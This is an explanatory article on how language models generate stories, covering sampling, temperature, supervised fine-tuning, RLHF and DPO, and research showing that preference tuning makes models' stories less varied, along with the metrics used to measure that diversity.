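# Story generation with language models: the need for varied output and the effects of preference tuning

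## How a language model is trained to write stories

Story generation is the use of a computer program to write fiction, usually in answer to a short written request. People now use large language models for this, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A request for a story has no single right answer. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, give the example "write a story about a dog on the moon", which one writer might turn into an adventure and another into a study of the dog's loneliness. A useful model therefore has to write good stories that differ from one another. Developers improve a model's writing partly by preference tuning, which trains the model towards the outputs that raters prefer. This tends to improve the stories but also make them more alike.

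### One reply is one draw

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next (a token is a word or a piece of a word). To produce a story, software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole story is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the story and $y_t$ its token number $t$, then

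$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi$ is the model and $y_{<t}$ is everything in the story before that token. So the prompt fixes a probability for every possible story, dreadful ones included, and each reply is one draw from that distribution. A reader can't judge the distribution from one reply, any more than a gambler can spot a loaded die from one roll.

Two stories sampled from a model almost never match word for word. Even if the most likely token had a probability of 0.9 at every step, the chance of drawing it at all 500 steps would be about 1 in 10²³. But two stories with hardly a sentence in common can still have the same plot, ending and character names, which is the kind of similarity that matters to readers of fiction.

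The user or developer can change how random the draw is with a setting called temperature. The model first gives each candidate token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i / t)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / t)}$$

Here $t$ is the temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1 three candidates have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. At temperature 2 these become about 47, 33 and 19 per cent, and at temperature 0.5 about 78, 20 and 2 per cent. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024), in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, give the usual range as 0 to 2, where 0 means in practice that the software always takes the most likely token. They tested temperature on the prompt "Write a story." and allowed only the 50 most likely tokens at each step, because otherwise the text quickly becomes incoherent, especially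 at high temperatures. Temperature applies to every token and can't be set separately for the plot, so a higher value makes the choice of a comma more random as well as the choice of an ending.

### The base model

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, adjusting it to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model. Olmo 3, a recent family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is unusually easy to study because the institute released the data and the intermediate versions along with the finished models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the base models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, many of them from web text.

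A base model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer requests. Lambert's (2025) textbook on the later stages of training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with the same question about Germany and then Italy. After the dog prompt, a base model might continue with a second writing prompt, a forum user's complaint about the first one, or a story. The stories would vary a great deal in kind and quality.

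This stage is now somewhat less distinct from the training that follows it. The Olmo team put examples of instructions and step-by-step reasoning into a later stretch of 100 billion tokens to prepare the model for that training. A recent "base model" may therefore have already trained on a fair amount of question-and-answer text.

### Supervised fine-tuning

All training after the base model goes by the name of post-training, and it usually opens with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

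$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts and example answers, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. This is the loss of the first stage again, on different data. The main change is that only the tokens of the answer count, so the model gets practice in producing replies and none in producing requests.

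The classic example of fine-tuning on written answers is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that came shortly before ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers. The fine-tuning set had about 13,000 prompts. The paper's sample tasks include "Write a story about a wise frog" and a tale of a bear who makes friends with a seal at the beach. For a story prompt, a contractor would write one story, and training would make each of its tokens more probable at its position. After enough such examples, the model answers the prompt with a story and then stops.

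Example answers now often come from other models. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for general chat, has 2.15 million prompts, about 302,000 of them from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The team replaced existing answers from older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with answers from GPT-4.1. A dog story in such a set probably comes from a model that has already been through post-training, so the new model imitates that model's habits as well as its skill.

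### From pairs of stories to a reward

An example answer shows the model one acceptable story, but not which of two acceptable stories is better. People can compare two stories with much less work than it takes to write another, and preference tuning uses these comparisons. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict the raters' choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

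For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into pairs (nine outputs make 36 of them), with a winner and a loser in each. To turn pairs into scores, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. It assumes that every story $y$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$. If two stories A and B answer the same prompt and have the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a rater prefers A is

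$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give even odds. A lead of one point gives a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of two points 88 per cent. Only the gap counts, so adding ten points to every story would change nothing.

The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer, which puts out a single number in place of next-token probabilities. Training adjusts it to make $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$ small on average, where $y_w$ is the story that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, such models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training data about 70 per cent of the time. That sounds modest until one sees that the labelers agreed with each other only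 about 73 per cent of the time. (Both figures cover every kind of task; agreement about fiction alone could well be lower.)

Raters in this procedure compare stories with one another but never judge the range of stories a model would produce. InstructGPT's labelers saw several outputs at once. They ranked them, rated each from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether it contained violence. The form had no question about how much the outputs differed. If all nine dog stories had ended with the dog gazing at the Earth, the labelers would have had no place to record it. The reward model can't judge variety either, because its input is one prompt and one story.

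### Training against the reward

In the second step the language model generates stories and the reward model scores them, with no further human labels. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts here. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

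The first term is the average reward of the model's own stories. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model after SFT. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over stories drawn from the model being trained, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used a $\beta$ of 0.05. With that value, a story that has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference model receives a penalty of about 0.12 points of reward.

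*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it is meant to preserve some variety, since without it the model could end up producing only a single high-scoring answer.

The standard algorithm for this step is PPO (proximal policy optimization), which raises the probability of the tokens in stories that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of those in stories that scored worse. To keep each step small, it stops pushing a token's probability up or down once it has shifted by a set fraction in the intended direction.

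In this step, the model trains on its own attempts at the dog prompt. Each attempt gets a score, whereas SFT gave the model a particular story to copy. If the reward model scores warm endings above bleak ones, warm endings become more probable.

### Direct preference optimization

RLHF needs several models running together and can be unstable. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They begin from a known fact about the objective above: its best solution takes the reference model's probability for each story, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

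$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, since it sums over every possible story. But it is the same for all stories that answer one prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that works directly on pairs, the method of direct preference optimization (DPO):

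$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

Here $h(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of a story $y$ since the start. The other symbols are:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen story and $y_l$ the rejected one, all from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$
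- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the frozen reference model
- $\beta$ is the same price of drift as before
- $\sigma$ is the squeezing function from the Bradley-Terry formula

At the first step, $h$ is zero for every story, and the loss is $\log 2$ for every pair. Training then widens the gap in favour of the chosen story, with the largest updates coming from pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. The loss depends only on this gap, so the probabilities of both stories can fall as long as the rejected story's falls further. Lambert points out that this often happens, and that researchers don't fully understand where the lost probability goes.

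Models now produce most of the preference pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the breakdown for Olmo 3: 125,000 pairs that match a large model's answer with a small model's, 125,000 in which GPT-4.1 picked the winner and the loser from the answers of a pool of 23 models, and 10,000 from longer conversations. In the first group, the winner is always the answer from Qwen3 32B, and the loser is the answer to the same prompt from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth the size. If the dog prompt fell into that group, the larger model's story would win without a person or model comparing the two.

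Many recent pipelines add another round of reinforcement learning, chiefly on tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) notes that Olmo 3's version has no KL penalty. A program can't check a story in this way, but this round alters the same model that will write stories. The developers of some large 2026 models go further and train a group of specialist models, then merge them by training one final model to imitate them. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3.

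### Two kinds of diversity

Chung and colleagues define a model's quality on a prompt as the average reward of the stories it generates, and its diversity as the average distance between pairs of those stories. Measuring diversity therefore requires at least two stories, whereas the reward can be computed for each story separately.

Kirk and colleagues define two measures of diversity, which can use any score $D$ of how varied a set of texts is. For within-prompt diversity, they draw 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts, apply $D$ to each set of 16, and average the 500 results. For across-prompt diversity, they take one output for each prompt and apply $D$ once to the whole collection.

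A model can have no diversity within prompts and still have plenty across them. For example, it might give everyone who typed the dog prompt the same story, and everyone who asked for a lighthouse the same quite different story. A loss of diversity across prompts is harder for any one user to notice, because the stories still have different subjects, as the prompts required. The dog story and the lighthouse story might both open with a smell and close with a quiet reconciliation.

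## Why fiction needs many different good stories

Whether this similarity does any harm depends on who reads the stories, and some readers may not mind it at all. A writer may ask a model for several drafts and keep the best one. Thousands of people may send nearly the same prompt and each read one story. Or one reader may ask for a new story every evening.

### One writer choosing among drafts

Suppose that a writer likes any given story from a model with probability $p$ and asks for $n$ drafts. If the success of one draft has no bearing on the next, the chance that the writer likes at least one of them is

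$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With a $p$ of 0.2 and five drafts, that comes to 67 per cent.

Another model might write better stories, with a $p$ of 0.3, but produce five drafts that are near-copies of one another. A writer who dislikes the first will dislike the other four, so the chance of getting a draft the writer likes stays at 30 per cent however many the writer requests. This model is better for someone who will read only one story, but with two drafts the varied model already gives a higher chance, 36 per cent.

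Variety is of little use if the stories are bad. Five varied drafts from a model with a $p$ of 0.02 give a 10 per cent chance of at least one hit, and the writer would have to read about 55 drafts to reach 67 per cent. With five drafts, a model can give up a good deal of average quality for variety and still serve this writer better than the near-copies would, as long as its $p$ stays above about 0.07.

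Only the varied model's drafts are treated as independent, although the software draws every draft separately for both models. The narrow model in effect writes the same story each time, so its 0.3 is the share of writers who like that story. For those writers all five drafts succeed, and for everyone else all five fail. With the varied model, each writer likes about one draft in five. A developer who compared the two models by average rating would pick the narrow one. Real models lie somewhere between these extremes.

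### Many people sending the same prompt

If a model gives a thousand people the same fairly good dog story, each of them may be happy with it, but the repetition becomes a problem when the stories appear together, for example in a magazine's submissions or in a classroom. This worry is realistic, since *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) found that stories by ten models were consistently more alike than human ones.

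Most of the experiments study a related question, whether people who write with a model's help end up with similar stories. The best known is Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024). They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story suitable for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote alone, another could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Then 600 other people rated the stories, at first without knowing that some of the writers had had help.

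Stories by writers with access to five AI ideas scored 8.1 per cent higher for novelty and 9.0 per cent higher for usefulness, meaning roughly how publishable the story was. A single idea brought smaller gains. The writers had also taken a short creativity test, in which they named ten words as different from each other as possible. Writers who did badly on this test gained the most from the AI ideas, while those who did well gained little.

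To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser turned each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with the average of the other stories in its group on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one AI idea raised the score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Both rises are small compared with the unaided stories' score of about 90. The paper also reports the first rise as 10.7 per cent, which is its share of the 8.1-point range among the unaided stories. The writers seem to have stayed close to what GPT-4 gave them, since their stories were about 5 per cent more similar to the AI ideas than unaided stories were. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by taking the AI's idea but the public gets a narrower range of stories.

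All the AI ideas for a given topic came from the same prompt. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) suspected that this was the real cause of the homogenization. They ran the prompt for one topic, an adventure on another planet, 30 times and got plots with an average similarity of 91. Then they had GPT-4o write 300 plots as ten invented authors, including a comedy-loving technophile from the Caribbean. Plots by different invented authors had an average similarity of 83.

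Wan and Kalman then repeated the writing experiment with these plots and 97 people. Access to AI ideas did not make the stories significantly more alike, and their average similarity scores were slightly lower than those for unaided writers. Wan and Kalman calculated that the experiment had only a 55 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed, so it can't rule out a slight rise in similarity. The result still fits the explanation that people's stories converge because the ideas they receive are so similar.

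An earlier experiment suggests which models have this problem. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) compared a base model, GPT-3, with a tuned one, InstructGPT, on argumentative essays rather than stories. For the study, 38 hired writers produced 300 essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a writer produced one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT. When the writer pressed a key, the model suggested five continuations, which the writer could accept, edit or ignore. Writers used the two models about equally, and each model wrote roughly a third of the text in the essays it was used for.

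Padmakumar and He reduced each essay to its key points and measured how much their wording overlapped with that of the key points of other essays on the same topic. The average score was 0.1536 for essays written without a model, 0.1578 with GPT-3 and 0.1660 with InstructGPT. Only the rise with InstructGPT was statistically significant. It came mainly from the passages InstructGPT contributed, while the writers' own passages stayed as varied as before. The two models were separate OpenAI products and may have differed in more than their tuning, but the result was an early sign that the loss of variety comes from training on human preferences rather than from model assistance itself.

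### Later experiments with newer models and longer stories

These experiments used models that are now old and gave participants little freedom in how to use them. Jo and Raghavan (2026) addressed both limitations in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, where 200 people wrote a story of 250 to 350 words and 400 people wrote a short sales pitch for a camera. Half of each group could use GPT-5-mini however they liked, as long as they used it at least once.

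The AI-assisted texts were still significantly more alike in 19 of 28 tests, which covered seven embedding models. But people had removed much of the similarity before submitting their texts. The model's first full drafts, many of which opened with "I woke up in", were on average 43 per cent more alike than the submitted texts. People who kept little of the model's wording wrote stories about as varied as those of people working alone. Jo and Raghavan also offered some participants a bonus for originality and others a bonus for technical quality. Among people with AI, the originality bonus made the sales pitches significantly more varied but had no significant effect on the stories.

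How much stories vary also depends a good deal on who thinks up the plot. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI and, on a later day, another with ChatGPT 3.5. They randomly assigned the students to different ways of working with the model. The average similarity between stories (where 1 means identical) was 0.71 among students who planned the story themselves and let the model draft it, 0.74 among those who worked with the model throughout, and 0.78 among those who let it do everything and only approved the results. The unaided stories scored 0.65, but every student wrote the unaided story first, so practice or fatigue may explain part of the difference between the unaided and AI-assisted stories.

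When the model did everything, the stories became more alike, and their ratings changed for the worse compared with those of students who worked alongside it. A single model-led story could still look rich, since these stories mixed about four genres each, while unaided stories mixed about three and a half. But the mixture was much the same from one model-led story to the next.

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) went further by including stories written without any people. Each story passed through a chain of six steps: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. In some chains a different person did each step, and in others a fresh copy of GPT-4 Turbo did each one. The prompts came from WritingPrompts, a collection of prompts and stories from the Reddit forum of that name.

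Raters gave the all-AI stories an average of 5.10 out of 7 for creativity, against 4.35 for the all-human ones. The diversity score, which is one minus the average similarity between stories for the same prompt, was 0.19 for the all-AI stories and 0.53 for the all-human ones. Two all-AI stories, produced separately, both featured a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter. Li and colleagues ran the model at a temperature of 0.5, which would tend to reduce variety. When a person wrote the plan and the model did the rest, diversity rose to 0.36 with no significant loss of creativity. Diversity was almost unchanged, at 0.21, when a person only gave feedback on the drafts.

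Experiments with several models and story lengths have therefore found a loss of collective variety, which is largest where the model makes most of the decisions. It is less clear how much readers mind, because the raters scored stories one at a time and were not asked about reading many similar ones. People who generate stories for themselves and never share them may not mind if their stories resemble a stranger's.

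### The reader who comes back

A person who reads many stories from the same model can more easily notice similarities between them. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) studies what such people ask for, using 573,453 English-language conversations from WildChat. These conversations come from a site that offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for permission to publish the chats. A language model labeled the conversations, and its labels closely matched the researchers' own on a sample of 300.

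About 34 per cent of the conversations involved a request for fiction, defined broadly to include role-play and erotica. However, about 2 per cent of the users who requested fiction accounted for more than 80 per cent of these conversations. Counting only one conversation per user reduces the share of fiction to 7.1 per cent. Visitors to a site for machine-learning enthusiasts are also unlikely to be typical chatbot users.

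Many of these people repeatedly ask for the same thing. Among users with at least two fiction conversations, an average of 42 per cent of opening prompts were repeats or near-repeats. For the top 2 per cent of users the figure was 69 per cent, and for the ten most prolific it was 85 per cent. Over several months, one user made thousands of requests for the same scene, in which a character from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!* goes into labour at school. Another asked for dozens of versions of a time-travel romance, changing small details such as whether a scarf was magical. Gupta and colleagues call the most persistent of these people "infinite story demanders".

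These readers like familiar plots, stock characters and happy endings, and someone who has been through the same scene a thousand times doesn't seem to miss novelty. This looks like a good argument against variety. Gupta and colleagues point out that researchers often mark a story down for being predictable, though a reader of romance or erotica may want predictability.

A user who sends the same prompt again presumably wants a story that differs in some way, since they could reread the first one. Gupta and colleagues suggest that many of these readers enjoy keeping the premise fixed and watching it play out differently each time. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) describes similar behavior on the role-play service Character.AI, where some users recreate plots they know or try out alternative storylines.

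Users may also repeat prompts because they are dissatisfied with the replies. The most prolific user often sent the same prompt several times and then worked part of one reply into a longer prompt, as if they had finally found a version worth continuing, like the writer in the drafts example. Under either explanation, a model with little within-prompt diversity would suit this user poorly. However, the researchers couldn't interview the anonymous users, and some may just find the scene comforting, in which case a few changes of wording would probably satisfy them.

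A model with a wide range can still write a happy ending for anyone who requests one. But if a model's stories are alike by default, a reader who wants to be surprised can't ask for a specific surprise without spoiling it. The default matters most to people who write short prompts, such as "write a story about a dog on the moon", which leave nearly everything to the model. In WildChat, the median opening prompt for fiction was 103 words long, so these users had already settled many details themselves.

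Other readers ask for a different subject every time, so across-prompt diversity matters most to them. A parent might ask for bedtime stories about a dragon, a train and a lost sock on three successive nights. If all three end with the hero learning the value of friendship, the child will soon be able to predict the ending.

### Other tasks with many good answers

Several other uses of language models also need many different good outputs. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) groups creative writing with brainstorming and open-ended questions as tasks that mostly reward variety, and Kirk and colleagues mention story generation as a use that needs output that is both varied and good. The arithmetic of the drafts applies almost unchanged to brainstorming, since a team often needs only one idea that works.

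AI assistance appears to reduce variety in brainstorming as well as in stories. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, pooled six comparisons from four studies, including Doshi and Hauser's and others on research proposals and business concepts. On average, AI assistance reduced the diversity of people's ideas by 0.86 standard deviations. That is a large effect, but it is based on few comparisons, and their results differed widely.

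In red-teaming, testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A model can write the attacks, but a hundred rewordings of one trick may expose only one weakness. Repetition is also a problem in synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for training other models, because a model learns very little from the thousandth near-copy of an example. Both tasks have at least some outside test of success, such as whether the attack works or whether the newly trained model improves. Stories are harder to judge because each one has to please a particular reader, and readers disagree about what is good.

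When a question has one right answer, variety in the answer is unwelcome, but other kinds of variety can be useful. If a model gives five different answers to "What is the capital of France?", at least four are wrong. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, argue that solutions to a mathematics problem may differ in method as long as they reach the same answer, whereas stories should differ in elements such as plot and setting. They judge variety by whether a user would see a meaningful difference between two responses.

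## Measuring how alike a model's stories are

Nobody can check thousands of stories by hand for differences that a user would notice, so researchers usually use formulas that reduce a set of texts to one number. Some formulas compare words and others compare meanings or plots, so the same set of stories can get a perfect score on one and the lowest possible score on another.

Here are four one-line plots for the dog prompt:

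1. A lonely dog on the moon befriends a robot.
2. Stranded in a crater, one homesick puppy finds an android companion.
3. Luna's only hound, pining for Earth, makes friends with a machine.
4. An abandoned terrier meets its first pal: some rusty lunar rover.

The sentences in the first set describe the same plot in different words. For contrast, the second set changes the plot by replacing only one verb. It starts with "A dog on the moon finds a robot and befriends it" and then replaces "befriends" with "buries", "obeys" and "betrays" in turn.

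### Counting words and phrases

The simplest measures count n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. The distinct-n score of a set of texts is

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

The one-plot set has 42 words, of which 38 are different, so its distinct-1 score is 0.90. None of its 38 two-word phrases repeats, so its distinct-2 score is 1, the highest possible. The four-plot set scores only 0.30 on distinct-1 and 0.40 on distinct-2, even though its plots are more varied.

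Longer texts also repeat more words, which lowers their score. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, deal with this by always drawing 40,000 n-grams at random. They tested six models of about 7 billion parameters on five tasks, one of which was continuing story prompts from WritingPrompts. Word-level and meaning-level diversity were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.14. On the story task, the instruction-tuned models used a richer vocabulary than their base versions but covered a narrower range of meanings. A developer who looked only at n-grams would have concluded that tuning had made the stories more varied.

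Guo and colleagues also compared grammar, using software that turns each sentence into a tree of grammatical relations. They found that the models used a narrower range of sentence structures than people did. More than 99 per cent of the models' structures fell within the range of those in human stories, but the models' range covered only 35 to 75 per cent of the human structures.

### Comparing meanings

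The usual way to get past wording is to compare embeddings. If $e_i$ is the embedding of story $i$, the mean embedding distance of $n$ stories is

$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \big(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so the formula averages the dissimilarity of every pair. An embedding model gives "puppy" and "hound" similar embeddings, and would probably put the four friendship plots close together. It might well put the sentences in the four-plot set close together too, because a general-purpose embedding mixes a text's subject with its events, and all four sentences are about a dog, a robot and the moon.

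Averaging the distances also understates differences in range between models. Suppose a model uses $m$ plots equally often, and the distance between two stories is 0 if they share a plot and 1 if they don't. Over a large sample, the mean distance is $1 - 1/m$, which is 0.90 for a model with ten plots and only 0.95 for a model with twenty.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, offer a measure that doubles in this case. It borrows from ecology the idea of an effective number of species. The user first picks a similarity function, which gives 1 for identical items, and fills in a table $K$ with the similarity of every pair of stories. The next step is to divide the table by $n$ and compute its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which are never negative and add up to 1. If the stories fall into separate groups of identical copies, there is one non-zero eigenvalue for each group, equal to the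 group's share of the set. The score is

$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The score runs from 1, when all the stories are the same, to $n$, the number of stories, when no two have anything in common. A score of 6 means the set is as varied as six completely different stories.

The result depends heavily on the similarity function. One option for the moon plots is the share of two-word phrases that two plots have in common, which is 0 for every pair in the one-plot set and 0.8 for every pair in the four-plot set. Another option is to give 1 to pairs with the same plot and 0 to all others.

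| Measure | One plot, varied wording | Four plots, similar wording |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Distinct-2 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Vendi score, by shared phrases | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Vendi score, by plot | 1.0 | 4.0 |

The Vendi score combines the similarities between stories better than an average does, but somebody still has to decide what makes two stories alike, including which plots count as the same.

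Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, compared 21 embedding-based measures, including mean distance and the Vendi score. They built collections of 10,000 items and varied, one at a time, the number of groups, how evenly the items were spread over the groups, and how far apart the groups were. A good measure should rise as each of these increases. Mean distance is the most popular measure, but several others did better on all three properties. The best overall was graph entropy, which links the embeddings into a network and measures the network's structure. However, the groups of real texts were Wikipedia topics, and stories written for one prompt mostly share a topic, so the ranking might be different for plots.

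Guo and colleagues also mention a measure by Stasaski and Hearst that relies on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Broadly, a set of texts counts as more varied if they contradict each other and less varied if they follow from each other. Stasaski and Hearst designed the measure for replies in a conversation, where "I love dogs" and "I have never liked dogs" are clearly different answers. It suits fiction less well, because a story in which a dog befriends a robot doesn't contradict one in which a different dog buries a robot.

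### Asking which of two stories is closer

Readers can compare plots directly, but they find it hard to rate the variety of a whole set. Guo and colleagues report that Tevet and Berant found people struggle to do this once a set has more than ten sentences. Thennal D K and Hatzel therefore gave their annotators an easier task. Each annotator read a reference story and two candidates, all written for the same prompt, and chose the candidate whose narrative was closer to the reference. Under the guidelines, they had to weigh the theme, the course of events and the outcome, and ignore style, setting, names and length.

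The stories came from ten models and from people on the WritingPrompts forum. Thennal D K and Hatzel chose 44 prompts, with two human stories for each. Every human story had 200 to 300 words and at least 100 upvotes. The two human stories for each prompt were posted within 15 minutes of each other, so neither author was likely to have read the other's story before writing. Each model also wrote two stories per prompt.

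Annotators in India and Nigeria judged 100 of these triplets, two to each triplet, and agreed 86 per cent of the time. When the reference came from one model and the candidates from a different model and a person, they judged the model's story closer to the reference in 91 per cent of judgments. When the reference and one candidate came from the same model, they always judged that candidate closer than the human story. Even when a person wrote the reference, they judged the model's story closer than the other human story in 73 per cent of judgments. The last two results come from only 7 and 11 triplets respectively.

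Thennal D K and Hatzel automated the choice for the full comparison of 53,240 triplets. GPT-5 summarised each story's theme, events and outcome, an embedding model turned that summary into numbers, and the method chose the candidate with the nearer embedding. Its choices matched the annotators' 82 per cent of the time, almost as often as the annotators matched each other.

The main result is a self-similarity rate, calculated from triplets in which the reference story and one candidate come from the same source. It is the percentage of these triplets in which that candidate is judged more similar to the reference than the other candidate is. A source would score about 50 per cent if its stories were no more similar to each other than to stories from other sources. Most of the large and mid-sized models scored between 80 and 90 per cent, though Kimi K2.5 scored 73.9. The lowest-scoring model,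 at 62.6 per cent, was a small version of Olmo 3 that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference tuning. Human stories scored 30.8 per cent.

A score below 50 means that a person's story was usually closer to a model's story than to another person's. Thennal D K and Hatzel's explanation is that large models write something like an average story. If each story is a point, the human stories are scattered widely around a centre and the model stories are bunched near it. The average squared distance between two human stories is then twice the average squared distance from a human story to the centre. So a human story will usually be closer to a model story than to another human story, even though the model stories differ little from one another.

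Comparing 30.8 per cent with 80 or 90 is a little unfair because two human stories normally come from different people, whereas a model's stories are compared with others by the same model. A single author who answered the same prompt twice might also repeat themselves. The similarity between different models is harder to explain this way. When the reference came from a model and one of the candidates from a person, the human candidate was the closer match only 9 to 17 per cent of the time against stories from all ten models. These models come from several companies, yet their stories were closer to each other than to human ones.

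The human score also depends on which models are in the comparison. Thennal D K and Hatzel repeated the test on smaller groups of models, using GPT-5 as the judge and keeping only the judgments in which it reported full confidence. The human score was 6.8 per cent for a group of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. It rose to 21.6 per cent among mid-sized open models and to 50 per cent among three small versions of Olmo 3. The small models' stories were also much alike, but they differed so much from human stories that they were no closer to a given human story than another human story was. This is consistent with the idea of an average story that only the stronger models seem able to write. Newer versions of these models have since come out and may score differently.

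### When quality counts too

The triplets don't record how good a story is. Thennal D K and Hatzel also had to leave out the base version of Olmo 3, because it didn't write coherent stories or keep to the word limit. Their study therefore can't show whether preference tuning leaves a user with fewer stories worth reading than a base model would. None of the formulas above measures quality either. A page of random words would score very well on distinct-n, and Friedman and Dieng advise using the Vendi score alongside a measure of quality.

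Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, measure diversity and quality together and reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They started with computer programs, where software can check both properties. Models wrote 32 programs for each of 108 loosely specified tasks. A program was valid if it ran without errors, and two programs were distinct if they gave different outputs for the same inputs. Preference-tuned models produced more valid, distinct programs than base models or models with only supervised fine-tuning.

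Stories have no such test, so Shypula and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini score the quality $V$ of each story and the similarity of each pair, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A pair of stories $g$ and $g'$ then contributes

$$V(g) \times V(g') \times \big(1 - \text{Sim}(g, g')\big)$$

and the score for a prompt is the average over a sample of pairs. This is a sliding scale rather than a bar that a story either clears or doesn't. Quality enters the formula twice. Two rather poor stories with a quality of 0.3 and a difference of 0.7 contribute 0.06, while two good ones with a quality of 0.9 and a difference of 0.25 contribute 0.20. The good pair counts for three times as much, although the stories in it are far more alike.

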